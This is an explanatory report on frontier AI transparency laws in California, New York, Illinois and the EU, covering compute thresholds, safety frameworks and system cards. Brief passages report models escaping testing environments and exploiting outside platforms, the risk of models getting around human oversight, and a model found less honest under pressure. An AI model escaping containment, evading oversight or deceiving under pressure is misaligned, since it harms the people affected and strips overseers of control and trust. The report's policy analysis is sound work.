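# Mandated transparency and incident reporting for frontier AI developers

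## Who must report, to whom and from when

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted transparency laws for frontier AI. These laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to publish their procedures for managing severe risks, describe each new model when they release it, and report serious incidents to a public authority. The three state laws mostly let each company decide what level of risk is acceptable, but require it to write down its procedures and follow them. The EU rules also require developers to assess and reduce the risks.

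All four respond to the same imbalance in information. A developer tests its model before release, runs unreleased versions on its own machines and sees the logs when one of them misbehaves, while everyone else, including legislators, mostly knows what the company has chosen to publish. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the California law into practice, argues that this makes rules hard to time, because writing them too early may entrench a bad policy and writing them too late may leave society exposed. The report takes its title from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report that preceded the law. The phrase refers to letting companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own risk management while giving government the means to check their claims.

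The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) acknowledges that some companies were already publishing safety procedures voluntarily, but concludes that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently. Incidents since then have made the concern more concrete. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November press release from the Governor of California, refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms.

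### The four regimes

California was the first state to adopt such requirements. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, a more demanding bill. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, and signed the amendments that gave it its final form on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. The amendments replaced much of the original text with language from California's law. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports. The Illinois law builds on the California and New York laws and adds a yearly independent audit.

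The state laws share their vocabulary almost word for word, so a few definitions serve for all three:

- A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escape from the control of the developer or user.
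- A *safety framework* (the statutes call it a "frontier AI framework") sets out the developer's procedures for assessing and reducing those risks.
- A *transparency report* accompanies the release of a new or substantially modified model.
- An *internal-use summary* is a confidential filing, by default every three months, about catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models.
- A *critical safety incident* is one of four listed kinds of event, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone.

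The EU rules are part of the AI Act, a general statute on artificial intelligence. Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. They must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for providers of "models with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. They must test the models, assess and mitigate the risks, protect the models against cyberattack and report serious incidents, meaning events or malfunctions that lead to certain listed harms. Providers can show compliance by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary code of July 2025, or by proving to the European Commission that another method is adequate.

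| Regime | Scope | Receiving authority | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations; full duties above $500 million in revenue | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | Transparency reports; incident reports within 15 days. Large developers: safety framework, internal-use summaries | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | New office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours. Large developers: also a disclosure statement and a share of costs | January 1, 2027 |
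| Illinois, SB 315 | Same thresholds | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General for incidents | As in New York. Large developers: also a yearly audit | January 1, 2027; framework and audits January 1, 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | General-purpose models on the EU market; extra duties for models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models; national authorities where appropriate | Documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary. Systemic risk: also testing, risk mitigation, cybersecurity, serious-incident reports | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026; models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 |

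As of December 2026, developers must file with California and the EU, and they have until January 1 to prepare for the New York and Illinois requirements. From 2027, Illinois requires a large developer's transparency report to summarize the risk assessments made under its safety framework, but the state doesn't require a framework until 2028. This gap should matter little because the same companies already need a framework in California.

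### Two thresholds in the states

Whether the state laws cover a developer depends first on the model it trains. A *frontier model* is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, counting each addition or multiplication. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, general in its output and adaptable to many tasks. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. In California and New York, the definition also refers to the computing power a developer "intends to use", so a company can come under the law on the first day of a training run.

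Under the second threshold, a frontier developer is a *large frontier developer* if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A smaller frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with such things as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to get in touch. It must also report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must produce the framework, the summaries of risk assessments and the internal-use summaries, and only they face civil penalties for breaking these duties. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that most of SB 53's requirements apply only when both thresholds are met, and that outside analysts at the time put only a few models above the compute threshold.

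The revenue test ignores a company's spending and valuation, so a laboratory that has raised billions and sold almost nothing gets the lighter duties even if its model is the best in the world. A laboratory controlled by a big technology company, however, must count the whole group's revenue. Status changes at the start of the year, so a developer whose revenue first passed $500 million in 2026 becomes a large developer on January 1, 2027. New York's original bill instead combined the 10^26 threshold with a $100 million training-cost test, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

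The EU sets no revenue threshold. It presumes that a model is among the most capable once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the state figure. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a lower threshold, roughly 10^23 operations, above which a model that generates language, or images or video from text, counts as general-purpose and its provider takes on the Article 53 duties.

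### Counting the operations

Engineers estimate training compute with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. The formula has a 6 because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Many current models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and for those models the formula includes only the active parameters.

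Take a model with 200 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25

That is nearly twice the EU threshold and less than a fifth of the American one. Its developer has systemic-risk duties in Europe and none under the state laws. Now take 500 billion active parameters and 35 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^13) = 1.05 × 10^26

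This one falls under all four regimes, but it exceeds the state threshold by only 5%, and the formula is rough enough to be off by much more than that.

The state definitions count initial training plus later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), reinforcement learning (training on the model's own scored attempts at tasks) and other material modifications. Suppose the 500-billion-parameter model had been trained on 30 trillion tokens, which takes 9.0 × 10^25 operations and leaves it under the 10^26 threshold. Its developer then runs reinforcement learning on 3 trillion tokens that the model generates. Training on those tokens takes 6 operations per parameter per token, or 0.9 × 10^25, for a total of 9.9 × 10^25, which is still under the threshold. Generating them takes about 2 more operations per parameter per token, or 0.3 × 10^25. That brings the total to 1.02 × 10^26, so the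 developer now has a frontier model.

A developer's legal position can depend on whether the computing used to generate practice material counts toward the threshold. The state statutes refer to computing "for" reinforcement learning but don't list what that includes. The natural reading includes generation, since reinforcement learning cannot happen without it, but a developer that would fall just short of the threshold if generation were excluded would have reason to argue otherwise. The EU rules are more explicit. The European Commission (2025) attached an annex on training compute to its July 2025 guidelines, and PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* lists synthetic data generation, along with pre-training and fine-tuning, among the things a provider must count.

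### What the tests miss or leave unclear

Training compute is an imperfect proxy for a model's capability. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) warned that a fixed compute threshold could be made obsolete by better algorithms or by distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, describes how a company could train a large model, distill it into a small one with similar abilities, and release only the small one, which may fall below the threshold. Curl suggests adding the teacher's compute to the student's, but concedes that this blurs where one model ends and the next begins. The computing a model does while it answers can also improve its answers, but doesn't count toward training compute. The Joint Research Centre,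 the European Commission's science service, discusses this issue in the conclusions of its report on training compute.

According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, late changes to SB 53 excluded models below its compute threshold. In the bill's findings, lawmakers acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Unlike the states, the EU can cover models below its threshold of 10^25 operations. The Commission can designate them as models with systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

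The rules are harder to apply to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download, because it is unclear whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's model must count the compute used to train the original. Curl thinks the California text seems to require this, and gives the example of Airbnb, which makes heavy use of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned a big enough Qwen model for customer service, it might technically become a frontier developer. Under the opposite reading, companies such as Cursor and Harvey could fine-tune a near-frontier model and sell the result without having any obligations under the law.

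Airbnb has a stronger argument that it is not a frontier developer than Curl allows, at least in California and New York. Both laws define a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", which suggests that only the company's own computing power counts. But the threshold refers back to a definition that includes "the original training run", which suggests that the original developer's computing power counts too. The Illinois definition omits the phrase about what the person has used, so a court there would have even less guidance. Curl would count all the computing power but limit the term "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business.

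Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

Foreign developers get no exemption anywhere. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the text of the RAISE amendments, applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. That appears to cover a foreign open-weight model that someone runs on a server in Manhattan, though collecting a penalty from a developer with no American office could be harder. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research, along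 with Empire AI, a research consortium. A non-European company must appoint a representative in the EU before placing a general-purpose model on the market there. Providers of open-source models are exempt from that duty and some of the paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk.

These laws only partly cover a model that its developer never releases. Under the state laws, a developer must publish a transparency report when it makes the model available to a third party, and sharing it with outsiders mainly for development or evaluation does not count. A large developer that keeps a model to itself therefore does not have to publish a report on it, but must still address internal use in its framework, file internal-use summaries and report critical safety incidents. A small developer in the same position has to do little more than report incidents. The EU duties depend on "placing on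 the market", which the Commission interprets to include internal use in a process that is essential to a product or service for others or that affects the rights of people in the Union. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

Outsiders can seldom check whether a developer has crossed the compute threshold, because the formula requires a parameter count and a token count, and developers often publish neither. Curl notes that Alibaba did not disclose the compute used to train Qwen, so neither regulators nor the companies that build on Qwen can tell whether those companies have crossed the threshold. For now, coverage under the state laws depends largely on each developer's own calculations.

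### Notification, registration and fees

In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once its model meets the 10^25 threshold or it becomes known that the model will. The second condition can apply before training starts. A developer that plans to train the 200-billion-parameter model above on 15 trillion tokens already knows that it will pass 10^25 operations, although it would only do so at about 8.3 trillion tokens, a little over halfway through training.

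The provider may use the notification to argue that its model does not belong in the category, for instance because it cannot match the most advanced models. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when the provider learns of the decision. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so objecting does not delay them.

From January 1, 2027, New York and Illinois will require large frontier developers to register. A developer without a current disclosure statement on file may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model wholly or partly in either state. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, three contacts and its owners. A privately held company must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more, now or in the past five years, while a publicly traded one lists only holders of 50% or more. New York requires renewal every two years, and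 the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires it every year. Both states require it sooner if ownership of the model or other reported information changes. California has no such filing, the law firm Davis Polk notes.

Despite the phrasing, registration is far from a licence, since neither statute expressly lets the agency refuse a statement because a model is dangerous. Registration does fund the regulator, with large developers in each state splitting the cost of administering the law pro rata. Each share could be noticeable because so few companies exceed both thresholds. Neither statute specifies whether "pro rata" means equal shares or shares by size.

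A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus any fees it owes. A full year of penalties comes to $365,000, less than a tenth of one percent of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. The list of filers, which both agencies must publish, may be more useful than the penalty. It will be the first official public record of which companies consider themselves covered, and a regulator could start by looking into any company conspicuously missing from it.

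### Who can move the lines

California requires its Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider how early a company can know that the law will apply to it, how simple it is to determine this, and whether people other than the developer can verify the answer. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited public comments until June 1, 2026.

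The Department can only recommend changes, so even if it concludes that 10^26 is the wrong threshold, that number stays until the Legislature passes another law. Because New York and Illinois have written the same number into their own statutes, a change in California alone would leave companies with different compute thresholds in different states. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, but lawmakers replaced that power with the yearly report, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. The European Commission, by contrast, must itself adjust the EU threshold when technology makes that necessary.

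The report that Newsom released on November 18, 2026 recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and expand incident reporting. The two thresholds in SB 53 still apply.

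## Writing and publishing a safety framework

These laws first require a large frontier developer to write a safety framework. Later filings, such as transparency reports, build on it. California already requires a framework, New York will from the start of 2027, and Illinois will from the start of 2028. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice commit to writing a similar document, but they give it to the AI Office and may never publish it in full.

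### The ten subjects

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must address. Suppose a developer thinks its next model might help someone build a biological weapon. The framework must describe how the developer defines and tests thresholds for dangerous capabilities. One threshold might be that the model can guide a person with basic training through making a known pathogen. It must also describe the mitigations that follow from the test results, such as filters that block certain questions. It must explain how the developer reviews the results and the mitigations before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company, and how the developer uses third parties to assess both.

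The framework must cover the cybersecurity of unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the filters. It must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and how internal governance ensures that staff follow the procedures. It must also address the developer's own use of the model, including the risk that the model gets around human oversight.

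The other two subjects concern the framework itself. The developer must describe how it takes account of national and international standards and industry best practice, and how it revisits and updates the framework. The section on updates must explain how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report, so the developer in effect sets the threshold for one of its own reporting duties.

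Developers also have some say over which risks to include. In the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, Michael Borgia of the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the words "foreseeable" and "material" in the definition of catastrophic risk let companies leave out risks they can plausibly call unforeseeable or immaterial.

### Describing an approach and following it

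The California Legislature set no minimum standard for any of the ten subjects. It requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each one and lets the developer choose the thresholds, tests and safeguards. A developer that rarely hires outside testers could arguably comply by saying so in its framework. But the developer must also "implement" and "comply with" what it has written, and the Attorney General can seek penalties if it does not.

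Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compares SB 53 with ten principles of AI governance and concludes that the law "merely provides disclosure of intent". This is a fair criticism of what the law requires a framework to contain, since no company has to show that its thresholds are sensible. But it understates the duty to comply with the framework, which lets the state enforce a company's stated intentions, although this matters less when those intentions are vague.

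California's law does not specify how much detail a description needs. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists this among the choices the state must make in implementing it. New York's version requires a description "in detail", but Michael Atleson of the law firm DLA Piper told the Cybersecurity Law Report that those words may make no difference to the frameworks.

It can even be unclear which document is the framework. Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, and in December 2025 it added a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) notes that the newer document's promise about updates follows SB 53 almost word for word. But the Responsible Scaling Policy also seems to fit the statute's broad definition of a framework. Anthropic could argue that only the compliance document is its framework for legal purposes. That would matter because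 Stelling, Murray and colleagues considered the May 2025 version of the older policy the more comprehensive of the two in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

### Changing the framework

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. New York's law sets the same deadlines.

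SB 53 does not define "material modification" and does not forbid developers from loosening their commitments. On a literal reading, a developer whose new model crosses a threshold could raise the threshold, release the model, and publish the change and the reasons for it up to 30 days later.

The justification for changing a framework doesn't have to list what changed. Microsoft used to promise in its framework to discuss possible improvements every six months, but in the February 2026 version it promises to do so at least every twelve. Its changelog describes this as "adjusting" the schedule to match regulatory obligations, which gives a reason for the change but leaves out that the interval doubled.

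Zhu looked for such gaps in eight revisions by six developers, comparing 392 material changes with the companies' own accounts. The accounts omitted 30% of the changes entirely. For another 34%, they mentioned the commitment or the kind of commitment but not how it had changed. Language models did much of the classification, and no second person checked it independently. When Zhu rechecked the results, the share of changes omitted entirely fell from 53% to 30%, so the split between the two groups is rough, but their combined share fell only from 67% to 64%.

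Zhu proposes that developers list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up copy of the old text would show every change, but readers would have to judge which ones matter. Anthropic publishes such copies for most of its revisions, but did not publish one for the largest, in February 2026.

### The EU's version

In the EU, the regulator sees the whole framework, though the public may see very little of it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice that deals with systemic risk, sets the deadlines. A company that has signed the Code must give its framework final internal approval within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office access to the unredacted text.

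Suppose a developer without a framework learns on March 1, 2027 that its next model will pass the 10^25 threshold. It must notify the Commission by March 15, approve the framework by April 12 and give the AI Office access by April 19. If it wants to release the model on April 19, it must approve the framework by April 5 and give the AI Office access by April 12.

Signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. They don't have to publish one if all their models count as similarly safe to, or safer than, certain reference models. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, criticized this limit for significantly reducing public scrutiny (CSET, 2025).

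The Code is stricter than SB 53 about what the framework must contain. For the main risks, companies must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. They may proceed with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. As CSET points out, companies still choose the acceptable level of risk, but they have to choose it in advance, which makes it harder to relax the standard just before a launch.

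The Code also requires companies to assess their framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate, for instance after a serious incident. The assessment must cover any failures to follow the framework and the reasons for them, which SB 53 doesn't require in its annual review. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote an example framework for the Code that marks which parts come from the Code or the AI Act.

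### Why vague commitments are safer

A developer might promise not to release any model that scores above 60% on a certain biology test unless its filters stop 99% of attempted attacks. It might instead promise "appropriate safeguards" for models with dangerous capabilities. If its next model scores 65% and the filters stop 98% of attacks, releasing it would break the first promise but probably not the second, because the company could argue that 98% is appropriate.

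Readers can learn from the first clause what the company considers dangerous and how good its defenses have to be, but they learn almost nothing from the second. A lawyer whose job is to avoid penalties still has good reason to prefer the second. When a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, it relied on a commitment in OpenAI's framework that was specific enough to argue about. The precise clause is also more work to maintain, since the company must publicly justify any material change to it.

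Companies have better reasons for some of the vagueness. Tests go out of date as models improve, and a company may not yet know which safeguard will work against a capability that no model has. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic when the technology is so uncertain. But they also found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development, where readers most need a firm answer.

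The law limits vagueness somewhat. A framework that never explains how the company sets thresholds would fail to cover one of the ten subjects, and the state can penalize a large developer for publishing a non-compliant framework. The law still allows a framework that covers every subject but commits the company to very little.

### How published frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% on one it fully meets, and firm promises score higher than discretionary ones. The "peer ceiling" is the score of an imaginary framework that combines the best provision any company has written for each criterion.

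| Area | What the criteria cover | Median | Highest score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known risks, search for unknown ones, scenarios | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Acceptable risk, measurable thresholds | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards, security, monitoring | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Responsibility, audit, oversight, openness | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
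| Overall | | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

OpenAI came second overall with 33%, and Cohere last with 8%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, which readers need to know to judge the thresholds. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. None promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. The companies did better on explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model, with ten scoring at least 50%.

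The scores rate companies' written frameworks against a deliberately ambitious benchmark. They do not measure compliance with SB 53, since a framework could score 18% and still describe all ten subjects. They also do not show how safe a company is, because they do not cover what it does. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

Rankings also depend on the method. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which considers more than the frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company has since rewritten.

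The peer ceiling shows that companies could triple the median score by adopting commitments that at least one competitor has already made. The ceiling for risk analysis is still only 39%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise found that frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, and that outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks remain limited.

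### Telling a testable commitment from an untestable one

Zhu quotes clauses from several 2026 frameworks, which differ a good deal in how easily an outsider could show a breach:

| Framework | When the clause applies | What the company promises | Could an outsider show a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, version 2 | Tests without safeguards suggest that a model has crossed the "high" risk threshold | No external release without strong evidence that safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower | Partly: the release is visible, but Meta judges the evidence |
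| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 (February) | Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead | Hardly: it depends on Anthropic's view of its lead |
| xAI, June | xAI has identified a systemic risk | Apply acceptance criteria, with a safety margin, to decide whether the risk is acceptable | Not from this clause, which gives no criterion |

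The strength of a commitment depends partly on its verb. Zhu ranks "must", "will" and plain statements of current practice as the strongest, followed by "intend to" or "aim to", then "may" or "consider", and finally "recommend". Anthropic's clause uses "will", but the promise ends when the company stops believing that it has a significant lead. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July 2026.

Meta's trigger is fairly good because it refers to a test result, though readers can check it only if Meta publishes that result. The exception is weaker, since "strong" evidence could mean almost anything. Because the clause says "externally", it does not restrict Meta's own use of the model.

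Zhu treats a list after "including" as a promise to cover at least those items, whereas items after "for example" can change without changing the rule.

The simplest way to check a promise is to try to describe an event that would break it. xAI's previous framework, from December 2025, required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie, so releasing a model that lied 60% of the time would have been a breach. This standard was very low, since a model that lied 49% of the time would have passed. But readers could see how low it was, which they can't do with the clause that replaced it.

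## Reporting on a new model at release and on internal use

A safety framework covers all of a developer's frontier models, so readers can't learn from it how any particular model did on its tests. They need the transparency report for that, and California is the only one of the three states that requires one so far.

### What the report must contain

SB 53 requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to publish seven facts about a new model: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A startup could fit this on one page, and almost none of it concerns safety.

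Large frontier developers must add summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments made under their framework, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to follow the framework for this model. Because the law requires only summaries, a developer can leave out its test questions and scores. A framework that calls for little testing will also lead to a short report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, notes that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. The final text only "encourages" developers to match industry best practice.

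Developers must publish the report before or when they deploy the model. They can include the required information in a larger document such as a system card, the report on tests and safeguards that many of them already published at release. This fits a pattern that the think tank CSIS describes in *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the state proposals that became law were mostly modest ones that mirrored industry practice.

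The drawback is that a reader may have to search for eleven items in a document of several hundred pages. Illinois will require the summaries in a machine-readable format, which Morrison Foerster links to verifying developers' claims about their models. Anyone could compare every company's results on a topic such as biological weapons if the state specifies common fields, but the requirement will add very little if the state accepts any searchable PDF.

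### The EU's two documents

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers to document a model's architecture, number of parameters, training methods, data, computing power and energy use, and to give this technical documentation to the AI Office on request. Developers often keep these details from the public. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods among the details Anthropic did not disclose about Claude Fable 5.

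Companies that follow the Code of Practice also file a report with the AI Office for each model with systemic risk, describing the model, the risk assessments and the safeguards. They must also explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make it unacceptable. SB 53 has no equivalent requirement, so a developer in California can report its test results without explaining why those results justified releasing the model.

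The model report is due by the time the company places the model on the market. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can file an interim report and take up to 15 more business days to finish the full one. The company must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. The state laws set no such schedule for transparency reports.

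### One system card against the list

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic published a system card of more than 200 pages for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks some tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser restrictions and is for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers all eleven items in SB 53, though some only briefly:

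| SB 53 item | What Anthropic provides |
|---|---|
| Website | Address on the cover |
| Contact | Link to a support page |
| Release date | Date on the cover |
| Languages | "Multilingual", with quality that varies by language |
| Output | Text only |
| Intended uses | Fable for general use; Mythos for vetted life scientists and, later, cybersecurity users |
| Restrictions | Link to the usage policy; description of blocked tasks |
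| Risk assessments | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, and misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) |
| Results | May help people with basic training make known weapons; below the thresholds for novel weapons and automated research; lower of two cyberattack tiers; "low" risk from misalignment |
| Outside evaluators | Most tests run in-house; METR assessed AI research ability, and other groups helped with biology tests |
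| Other framework steps | Filters, access controls, a bug bounty and protection against theft of the weights |

Anthropic could have met the statutory requirements in a few pages. Much of the card covers matters that SB 53 doesn't mention, such as political bias, child safety and performance on coding tests. Anthropic also gives actual scores, such as 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, both above the 0.80 it considers notable. It includes unflattering findings too, for example that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

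Even so, readers can't check some of the most important conclusions. A model meets Anthropic's higher threshold for biology if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a novel weapon. In an automated test of RNA sequence design, the model beat the 75th percentile of 57 human participants, one of Anthropic's benchmarks for notable capability. Anthropic considers such tests necessary but not sufficient, and gave more weight to experts who worked with the model and found that it had poor strategic judgment and rarely had new ideas.

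That answer may well be right, but Anthropic doesn't specify what scores or expert ratings would have changed it. The panels were also small. Two chemistry experts considered the model's help comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while a third gave it zero out of four.

The same problem arose with the next version in November. Graders estimated that scientists would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for an earlier Claude model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the model fell short of the higher biology threshold but asked what number would have crossed it.

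Automated AI research is even harder to judge from outside. One way a model can cross Anthropic's threshold is through a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which the company checks for by looking for a sustained doubling of its own pace that it can attribute to AI. Anthropic reported in September that its internal measures showed no such doubling, but it redacted many of those measures from the public account.

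METR, the nonprofit evaluator, had ten business days of access to the model, scores on 212 benchmarks, and an interview with an Anthropic employee. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. But METR stressed that it wasn't verifying compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds, and it relied partly on a source it could not disclose.

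Mowshowitz reports that in early November METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and potentially by up to 3 times. Mowshowitz therefore disputes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 stays below the threshold. METR's range includes values below and above a doubling, so a reader would need the redacted measures to decide who is right.

Another part of the September card is easier to check. Anthropic tests whether models can find the causes of technical problems its engineers have already solved, and expects a model that could replace its research staff to score at least 85%. If a future model scores 90% and Anthropic still places it below the capability threshold, readers will know to ask why.

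### Modified models and limited releases

Each developer's framework defines when a model has been "substantially modified" and needs a new report. A long new training run would presumably count, but it is less clear whether a change to the safeguards alone would.

Suppose Anthropic relaxed the biology filters on Fable 5.1 without retraining the model. The classifier that decides whether to block a conversation is a separate model, so on a literal reading the frontier model would be unchanged and Anthropic would owe no new report, even though users could now get help that the filters used to block. A company could also make ten small updates that together change the model substantially, though none does so alone. A framework could cover both cases by counting changes to safeguards as changes to the model and by comparing each version with the last one the company reported on.

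Limited releases are mostly clearer, because California's law sets no minimum number of customers for a deployment. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI first offered the model on September 3, to customers in a program called Daybreak. OpenAI published the system card the same day, which the law required if the model exceeds the compute threshold.

The exception for access mainly for development or evaluation is harder to apply. It clearly covers an outside laboratory that tests a model for dangerous abilities. But companies also give customers early access, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. If a hundred businesses use a model in their daily work for a month and send comments, the developer could call this evaluation and postpone its report. SB 53 doesn't limit how many customers can have such access or for how long.

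### Late, missing and corrected reports

California has no equivalent of the EU's 15 extra days, so a report published the day after deployment is late. The deadline can also lead companies to publish system cards that aren't quite finished. The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records substantial edits on September 9, six days after release. OpenAI clarified how its alignment tests related to the model's training and expanded its warning that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable. Customers who decided to use Astra before the edits didn't have the fuller warning.

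Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 also needed corrections two days after release, some of them to figures that named the wrong version of the model. SB 53 doesn't require a change log, so both companies deserve credit for letting readers see what they changed.

A missing report can be harder to identify than a late one. If a company releases a powerful model without publishing a report, outsiders usually can't tell whether it is breaking the law or trained the model with fewer than 10^26 operations and so didn't have to publish one.

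### Evidence on reporting quality

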